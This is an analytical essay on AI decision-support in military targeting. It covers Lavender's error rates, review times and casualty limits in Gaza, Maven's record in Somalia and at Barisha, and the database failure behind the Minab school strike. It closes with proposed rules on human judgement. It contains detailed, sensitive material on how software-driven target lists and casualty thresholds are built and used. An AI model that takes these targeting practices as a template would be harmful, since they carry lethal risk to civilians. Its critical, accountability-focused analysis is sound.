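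Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. By comparison, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said his forces typically allowed no civilian deaths for a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

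The software estimated how many civilians were in a house by taking the number of people who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, a house of ten was counted as having five people in it. It might really have held nobody, all ten, or several families hiding together, as one source said had happened. A soldier described a similar method to Dwoskin. Analysts used phones connected to a nearby mobile mast to estimate what share of a district's residents remained, and the program showed a green light for a building if the figure was 25% or less. If the estimate was 25% but half the people still there had no working phone, the true figure would be 50% and the light would still be green. Many of the people missed would be children, who often have no phone.

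Abraham's sources said that after strikes on junior militants, the army no longer checked how many people had died or whether the target was among them. Staff therefore could not learn from the results when the software was wrong.

### What a 10% error rate implies

If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, that is 3,700 people, or about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. Lavender could therefore have classified nearly every civilian it scored correctly and still have put thousands of them on the list. The officers drew their sample from people Lavender had already marked in Gaza, so it reflects how rare militants are there. This avoids one problem with the 90% shown on the screen in the earlier example of the rocket commander.

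The accuracy of this calculation still depends on the size of the sample and on whether the checkers knew who belonged to Hamas. If the sample contained 400 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or between 2,600 and 4,800 people. If the checkers used the same loose definition of membership as the developers, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

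The threshold matters even more. Suppose the army took its sample when the list held 20,000 names, 2,000 of them wrong, and then lowered the threshold to add another 17,000. People with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so perhaps 30% of the new names would be wrong, or 5,100. The whole list would then have an error rate of 19%, although the official error rate would still be 10%. These numbers are invented, but the senior officer who described the lowered threshold, whom Abraham calls B., said that lowering it added police and civil defence staff to the list.

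The figure is also not an estimate of how many people died by mistake, because nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. It leaves out strikes on houses that correctly identified targets had already left. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had left before the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., when two other families were in the building. If Lavender had identified 90% of targets correctly, and the target had left before one strike in ten, only 81% of strikes would have hit a militant's house while he was there.

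### Twenty seconds or five hours

The 20-second figure comes from B., who said he spent that long on each target at this stage and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person working without breaks could check all 37,000 names once in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The 20 seconds covered only the check that the target was a man, since B. said the examination of collateral damage came afterwards.

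B. did dozens of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty checks would take 20 minutes. If he had done nothing else in an eight-hour shift, he could have spent eight minutes on each. He probably had other work, but the checks seem to have been short mainly because the army asked for so little checking.

Dwoskin reports that vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. About 300 soldiers worked in the target centre around the clock early in the war. If all of them had vetted Lavender's list at three minutes per name, each would have needed about six hours. At five hours per name, the work would have taken each soldier 77 eight-hour shifts, or more than two months of daily shifts.

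This second account focuses more on the standards commanders set. Before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human sources had to support a prediction from Lavender. Commanders reduced this to one when the war began, and in some cases soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. One person thought it was acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but said "they sometimes cut all the work".

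Kahn and colleagues write, citing the Post's investigation, that the report of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The claim about confidence levels is well supported, but the claim about review times goes further than the Post does, because one of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. The two investigations are compatible if practice varied between units and from week to week.

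They also agree on who made the important decision. An analyst who accepts a score because he trusts it too much shows automation bias, and training him to be more sceptical would help. It would not help if he is following an army policy that requires him to accept the score.

### What the military denies

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

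*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), a longer statement that the military updated in October 2026, says that Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research and that neither system may be the sole basis for identifying a target. According to the statement, an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, another intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike. The commander must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage case by case rather than by category, as the proportionality rule requires.

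Much of the IDF's statement describes what the procedures require, while the officers described what people did, so both can be true if commanders relaxed the procedures or staff ignored them. But two of the conflicts are factual. Officers said that a fixed number of civilian deaths was permitted for all junior militants without individual assessment, which the IDF denies. People in both investigations also said that Lavender scores individuals, which is hard to reconcile with the IDF's description of it as a database.

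Some public evidence supports the officers on this second point. In 2023 the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lectured at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Abraham obtained a recording and the slides. These show that the unit had built such a tool and used it in 2021, but not that the tool was Lavender or how officers used it after 7 October.

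The military publicised Gospel's speed. In November 2023 it announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, and in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database it acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". It also said that the system reduced civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

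The review times, the error rate and the permitted deaths per target still rest on testimony. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools use faulty data and inexact approximations. But it acknowledges in its news release *Gaza* that nobody has been able to document when and where the military used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

The witnesses also disagree about timing. The army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. A third source said the army began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later, when its brigades had entered Gaza. The officers worked in different places and remembered events months later, so these differences don't discredit them, but they make it hard to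 say how many deaths followed from Lavender's lists.

### New testimony and new disputes

In September 2026 Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They had interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. Abraham and Szor (2026) conclude that the mass killing of civilians was premeditated and not a by-product of the war against Hamas. Some of the testimony had already appeared in Abraham's articles, so not all 24 are new witnesses.

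One officer said he knew of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about its life before he cleared the strike. He described a television programme, prayer, a crying baby and a man talking to his wife. Asked why he had cleared the strikes, he answered, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." His account counts against the idea that a score makes killing possible by hiding the person behind it, because he knew much more about these families than a score could have told him and approved the strikes anyway. Requiring approvers to watch footage of a target may therefore achieve little if they believe their superiors want destruction.

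In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece in the Jewish Chronicle, Zlochin (2026) objects that the film presents a system for minimising casualties as deliberate mass killing. He also questions whether the film's witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. A limit on expected deaths can be a safeguard, because a limit of 15 stops a strike expected to kill 16. But it also worked as permission to kill 15 unless someone still weighed each strike within the limit. The IDF says that each strike was weighed, but several officers say that this did not happen.

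Lavender's legality is also disputed. In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), on the German site netzpolitik.org, Rainer Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock discuss an analysis that found Lavender violates humanitarian law. If the army knowingly accepted a 10% error rate and asked only for a check of the target's sex, it is hard to see how it did everything feasible to verify its targets. But that conclusion depends on the officers' account of how the army used the system. The same software would raise fewer legal problems if an analyst investigated every name.

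### "The machine did it coldly"

B. defended the software. He told Abraham that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said that everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly," which "made it easier."

This witness's account strongly supports Arkin and Heller's argument. An officer grieving for a friend might see every young man living near a Hamas base as a militant, but the friend's death would not change Lavender's scores for those men. Lavender would also apply the same criteria to a thousand men, which no group of exhausted people could do. It may well have kept some innocent men off the list whom angry officers would have put on it.

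Nobody has tested this, and B.'s comparison leaves out what officers did before the war. They had to build a case against each commander from several pieces of evidence, which gave them less room to act on anger than a free choice would have. Grieving soldiers also could not have selected tens of thousands of junior militants by hand in a few weeks. The software may have made individual choices less vengeful, but it also made far more of them possible.

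Other officers saw a desire for revenge in the policy itself. D. said that the rules on casualties were so permissive that they "had an element of revenge", though nobody had told staff that revenge was the aim. A. used the same word for the atmosphere in the army, and B. himself called it "painful and vindictive". Lavender's lack of emotion could not correct this, because people had decided that every junior militant was a target and that it was acceptable to kill 15 civilians along with each one. Officers could then approve the names the system supplied without feeling any hatred.

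B.'s last sentence may mean that the software saved work, which he also said, or that it lifted some of the burden of deciding who should die. The second meaning would fit the experiments in which people felt less responsible when a machine advised them. But this is one man's remark about himself, and he had not lost all feeling. When the army bombed a battalion commander's location in December 2023, knowing that more than 100 civilians would die, B. felt that this crossed "some red line".

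His testimony therefore supports both the hope that a machine can keep grief out of targeting and the fear that it can carry out a vengeful policy without anyone hesitating. The two concern different decisions, because Lavender could take emotion out of choosing between one man and another, but people who had just been through 7 October still decided whom to count as a target and how many bystanders could die.

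### Software, casualty limits and pace

Suppose the army bombs 100 houses, each containing one marked man and ten civilians, the numbers A. used as an example. If everyone dies and 10% of the men were marked by mistake, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. If the software made no mistakes and all 100 men were militants, the strikes would still kill 1,000 civilians. Cancelling the ten mistaken strikes without replacing them would lower the civilian toll to 900. With a limit of five civilian deaths per strike, none of the 100 strikes could go ahead while the families were at home.

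B. said that after the first week of the war the army cut the casualty limit from 15 to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was there. The army then raised the limit again. The software was presumably much the same throughout, so this is the best evidence that the limit had a large effect of its own. But it comes from one witness, who did not say how many strikes the lower limit prevented.

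The demand for speed is harder to isolate because it affected everything else. B. said superiors shouted "Bring us more targets", and the army responded by lowering Lavender's threshold. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, without a machine recommendation, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* became more reluctant to follow software when a strike would kill many civilians, but they had no superiors pressing them for more targets.

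Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, traces the pressure to the top of the government. According to an Israeli newspaper account he cites, the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets", and demanded that the army bring down buildings. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. The total was more than twice that of the 51-day war of 2014.

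Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and could not have carried it out on this scale without AI. The shortage of approved targets had acted as a restraint, even though it came from slow procedures rather than compassion, and software that fills a target bank removes that restraint. But Netanyahu's reply suggests that without the software, an army under orders to bomb buildings regardless of targets might have dropped as many bombs with less idea of who was inside. One of Abraham's sources considered the strikes on junior militants more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises just for deterrence.

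The software therefore contributed most clearly to the killing of junior militants at home, which required tens of thousands of names and addresses that people could not have compiled in time. Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), argue that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". This matches the officers' accounts of Gaza, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that combining intelligence by machine could, in theory, also give analysts a more rigorous picture of each target.

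Sources told Abraham that by April 2024 the army no longer mass-produced junior targets to be bombed in their homes, partly because of American pressure. E. said the main reason was to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The software that linked people to houses had also become less useful because most of Gaza's population had left home, and none of these reasons involved an officer refusing to approve a name on the list.

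## The Maven system from Somalia to the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the US military struck a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The site was on a list of targets that the military had prepared with Maven, and its database listed the site as a military facility. The Americans who carried out the strike seem not to have known that civilians were there, whereas in Gaza at least one Israeli officer cleared strikes on homes knowing that families were inside.

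### From drone video to a shared screen

Maven began as a Pentagon programme to speed up targeting with AI. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes its two main parts. One is image recognition, for which contractors trained algorithms on many images and on drone video. The military then ran these algorithms on live feeds to detect people and vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, a shared display made by the software company Palantir that combines data from drones, radar, satellites and written reports. Google was the programme's first technology partner, but pulled out in 2018 after protests about its involvement in AI targeting.

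Joining the two means an analyst no longer has to watch hours of video for a truck and then search other programs for reports about the place where it stopped.

The two parts can fail in different ways. Image recognition can miss or mislabel an object, but an analyst can often catch the mistake by looking at the picture. The display relies on records that other people wrote, sometimes years earlier, and an analyst can't tell from the screen whether a building's record is still accurate.

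The military wanted Maven partly so that targeting would need far fewer people, according to doc.surf's *2026 Minab school attack*, a copy of Wikipedia's article. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), found that preparing lists of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which is meant to secure its funding and spread its use across the armed forces.

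*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. The monthly figure averages about 430 a day, almost the same pace as Israel reported for its first five weeks in Gaza. By July, US Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

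### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, at an airbase that American special forces used in their long campaign against the insurgent group al-Shabaab. Developers had first trained Maven's algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the system's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

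Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The Intercept published the same investigation under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike in this table are calculated from the other numbers.

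| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for about 19.

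Maven may have contributed to both, since it was meant to find more targets and find them faster. But shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the deaths per strike or both, even without Maven. The Intercept (2019) had already reported that American attacks in Somalia had at least tripled under Trump.

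One strike from the later period shows how this could happen. On 1 April 2018, an American drone killed a woman and her young daughter near the town of El Buur. A secret military investigation blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. The investigator still found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement. Haste and inexperience can lead to such a strike whether or not the team uses AI.

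The data have weaknesses. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the later period combines the work of two organisations. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions over the whole campaign. Shabibi's two periods alone total 104, so they probably include strikes for which American responsibility is less certain. But the official figures are much less credible. In early 2020 US Africa Command still acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, the woman and child at El Buur, although its internal documents listed seven reports of civilian harm from the first half of 2019 alone, according to The Intercept (2020).

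Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but Maven may still have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. A researcher could separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules by comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules.

The military may not have the records to do this. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said publicly that AI helped choose the targets in that series of strikes, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when reporters asked, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI (Airwars, 2026). An armed force that doesn't record which strikes used AI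 can't learn whether the software makes its strikes safer.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old labourer, home from an olive press.

Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters hit the vehicle. The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became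 public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

On this account, the software made no mistake. Manson writes that early versions of Maven detected objects in new terrain with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%. But at Barisha there really was a vehicle. Image recognition could not determine whether the men inside were dangerous.

If Maven had also missed the vehicle, the three men might well have got home. Better detection protects civilians only if someone has the time and means to identify the people detected. During a raid, a commander with troops a few hundred metres away has good reason to fear a vehicle that nobody had noticed, and an alert from the software adds to that fear.

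### The strike on the school

Children were in class at Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on Saturday 28 February 2026, a working day in Iran. US officials said the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran took place at 9.45 local time. The provincial governor said missiles hit the school an hour later, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been inside the compound. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites satellite imagery analysed by Amnesty International showing that a wall was built between them at some time between 2013 and 2016. The compound may no longer have been in military use. According to doc.surf, Minab's mayor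 said it had been closed for about 15 years and that the school was the only working facility there, but other accounts describe an active base.

The missiles landed where they were aimed. In an article that The Business Standard republished as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, Reuters reported that satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, including the one that destroyed the school. Human Rights Watch also concluded that the attackers had used accurate guided weapons and that the explosions did not come from stray ones.

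Sources disagree on how many people died. In March, OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) gave a reported toll of 168, and Livingstone's article gives at least 168. Later counts are lower. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. O'Connor uses the prosecutor's figure. Airwars records at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded in an entry updated in October. Hudson gives a range of 155 to more than 175 from Iranian authorities. The figure of 178 in The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) includes people killed by a second strike in the town of Lamerd that day.

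The United States has never formally accepted responsibility for the strike. Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, and said on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawk cruise missiles, the type seen in video of the attack. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cooper came closest to accepting responsibility in May, when he said the incident "correlated" with an American strike.

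### An old record and a correction in the wrong system

Bloomberg's investigation, published in September 2026, relied on sources involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the investigation in detail. Its headline overstates the findings, because reliance on AI was only one of several failures that Bloomberg's sources described.

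The first was that American databases still listed the whole site as a military facility, although commercial satellite images showed that the school had its own walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, so the military was still planning from the wrong information almost seven years later.

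Specialists in civilian harm might have caught the error, but none reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut its staff for this work by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, on the orders of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The team at Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, went from ten people to one. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg blamed the lack of a review on both the cuts and decisions about the team's role.

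The third failure was haste. The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. They used Maven to prepare the target lists, and the system recommended the school site as one of the targets for the first day.

According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Some of them expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding errors in the intelligence. The company also said there was no evidence that its software was to blame for the strike.

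Both accounts may be true. If nobody designed Maven to look for outdated records, it worked as intended and the staff were wrong about what it did. This differs from the automation bias in the experiments, where people accepted a machine's answer instead of their own. The staff in the Minab case may have had no answer of their own, and they took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked.

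This mistake resembles the one on the Vincennes, despite the difference in technology. The crew had standing guidance to treat an aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy, and the planners had a database that listed the school as a military site. In both cases, people in a hurry relied on a label that others had written or kept when they were under no time pressure. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

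### Who made the decision

The Pentagon has not named the person who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision and AI had helped with the targeting. Bloomberg also describes Maven as informing a decision that people made.

The approval may have involved little judgement about civilians. In the US military, a decision can go to a more senior officer when the estimate of civilian deaths is high. Anyone who assumed the school was a naval building would have estimated few or no civilian deaths, so the estimate would have given no reason to involve a more senior officer or to look again.

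The role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is even less clear. Hudson, citing the Washington Post, writes that the military used Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign to process classified intelligence, suggest coordinates and rank targets. By then, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. If Claude helped rank the targets, it would have used the same incorrect record as everyone else.

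The Pentagon's findings would settle some of this. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, asked Hegseth on 13 October for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the findings were still unpublished.

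### Whether the attackers did enough to verify

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Commenting on the Minab strike within days, Janina Dill, an expert on the laws of war at Oxford, said that attackers must "verify the status" of what they target and that failing to do so could violate international law (New York Times analysis, republished by Pan-African News Wire, 2026). *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis for Just Security, adds that the law of armed conflict requires the military to learn from the strike and reform (Orenstein, 2026).

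Whether the attackers broke this duty depends mostly on what was feasible. In their favour, they had to prepare more than 1,000 targets in a few days, and nothing in the official database gave them reason for doubt. The presumption that a school is civilian applies in cases of doubt, so it did not protect these children if nobody doubted the record.

The database had listed the site for years, and the building was not going to move. The United States also chose when to start the war and how many targets to hit on the first day, so it created much of the time pressure itself. This error was easier to find than some. The school had a public website with photographs of its pupils, and anyone comparing the record with a recent satellite image would have seen the playground. Checking each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would have taken 167 hours, or about one working day for 21 people.

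It is therefore hard to argue that the United States did everything feasible, but this does not settle who was at fault. An officer who received the target on a list may have had good reason to assume that others had verified it. The criticism is stronger against those who set the pace, cut the specialists, and let staff rely on Maven for a check without finding out whether it performed one. Under the test from the Galić case, a reasonable commander would have found this out before relying on Maven.

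Human Rights Watch asked whether those responsible should have known that the school "would be full of children and their teachers before midday". A missile at three in the morning would have destroyed the same building, but the children would have been at home. The attack would still have been unlawful if the attackers should have known the building was a school. Striking at night doesn't suit every fixed target, since many people sleep next to military sites, but it would have protected these children even if the planner had never discovered the error.

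In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, chaired by the jurist Sara Hossain, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime, a more serious finding than a failure to verify. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring compound had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the building.

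The finding is compatible with Bloomberg's account, in which the missile hit the intended building but the record of that building was wrong. Someone can aim at a building without knowing what it is, so the finding need not mean that the attackers intended to kill children. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators found American forces had acted recklessly, which also fits that account.

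News accounts of the mission's report quote different crimes. Anzalone and Shalev quote "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission may have found both. On either charge, a prosecutor would have to prove what particular people knew, and to a higher standard than reasonable grounds. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, but the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. A planner who sincerely but carelessly believed the database might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the treaty's. The state can have broken its duty to verify even if no individual committed a crime.

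### What compassion could have done

Lussu held his fire because he saw a man light a cigarette. If the published accounts are right, the planners of the Minab strike saw a description of a military site and a set of coordinates. However compassionate they were, they could still have approved the strike, because nothing they saw would have prompted pity. Like Sparrow's missile officer, they did not know who was at the target.

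Revulsion also depended on someone telling the planners about the school. Türk spoke of the "visceral horror" that the bombing evoked, and most people who planned the strike would presumably have felt it too if they had seen the classrooms beforehand. But knowing about the school would have been enough on its own to stop an officer who intended to follow the law.

One analyst in the American system apparently did see the school in time, and recorded the changes in 2019. Stronger feelings about the children might have led the analyst to go beyond the duties of the job, call the owner of the main database and insist on a correction. But a targeting system shouldn't depend on one analyst's persistence years before anyone plans a strike, when a link between two databases would achieve the same correction.

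Several ordinary procedures could have told the planners about the children:

- A rule that nobody may approve a fixed target without a recent image would have shown them the playground.
- A search for the site's name and location in public sources could have turned up the school's website.
- A link between the two intelligence systems would have put the analyst's 2019 note next to the record.
- A civilian-harm specialist would have had the job of asking who used the buildings near the base.

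None of these requires the person doing it to feel anything, although people who care about civilians are probably more likely to insist on them. Compassion may have its greatest effect well before a strike, when officials decide how many specialists to employ and how many targets to attack in a day. Those officials have time to think, unlike the people finalising the list. However, an official who felt no pity but wanted to obey the law would have the same reasons to keep the specialists.

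Procedures also work only if someone acts on the information they produce. The Israeli officer went ahead despite knowing about the families, but knowing about the children would probably have stopped the Minab strike.

### Central Command's changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven on dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more public information about civilian activity around targets and strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

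These changes address the actual error. A program can compare thousands of records with recent images without getting tired, and the signs of a school at Minab were visible from space. Using AI this way can also strengthen restraint, because the software gives people reasons not to strike. Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them.

The benefit still depends on what people do with the warnings. Suppose Maven checks 1,000 targets, of which 20 rest on outdated records. If it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound records, it will produce 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Analysts would need about 34 hours to investigate all 67 at half an hour each, and only about one in four would be correct. Under pressure to deliver targets, they might start to dismiss the warnings.

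The two outdated records that the software missed may be the more dangerous ones. Before the Minab strike, some staff wrongly believed that Maven checked for outdated intelligence. Now that it does, they have a better reason to trust an unflagged target and less reason to look at a recent image themselves. A human reviewer who also looks at some unflagged targets would help catch such errors and show how often they occur. These reviews would need staff, and Central Command had one civilian-harm specialist left at the time of the strike.

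Lewis thinks checking the results of strikes matters more than settling whether a person or a machine should decide. If investigators had to publish what went wrong after a strike like the one on the Minab school, other commands could look for the same fault in their own records. Armed forces can learn from such reviews without releasing them, but outsiders then can't tell whether they have learned anything.

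Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own, and that commanders still decide. Maven also can't correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. After Maven flags a school, someone still has to change the record in the main database, and nobody completed that step in 2019.

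## Proposed rules to protect human judgement in AI-supported targeting

Central Command decided on its own to change Maven after the Minab strike, and it could also decide to reverse those changes. A more lasting rule would have to come from a government, a treaty or the contract under which a company sells its software. Most existing proposals concern autonomous weapons, and only some apply to the analyst who approves a name on a list.

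### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

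This rule is mainly about equipment. It requires the weapon to leave room for judgement but doesn't specify how much judgement anyone must use. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement.

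There is a case for keeping the phrase vague. A Patriot crew facing incoming missiles can't deliberate as long as a planner with a week to study a building, so no fixed amount of judgement would suit both. Three senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, and they could decide what is appropriate each time. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review.

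The directive covers only some decision support systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator, so it covers armed drone software that draws boxes around vehicles. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably doesn't cover a shared display at a headquarters, such as the Maven Smart System.

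It also addresses a different kind of failure from the one at Minab. Its guidelines are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. The missile at Minab hit the building on the list. Perhaps nobody intended to attack a school, but testing the missile more thoroughly would not have corrected the building's record.

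The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump in June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and does not mention human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published its argument that the definitions needed only modest changes.

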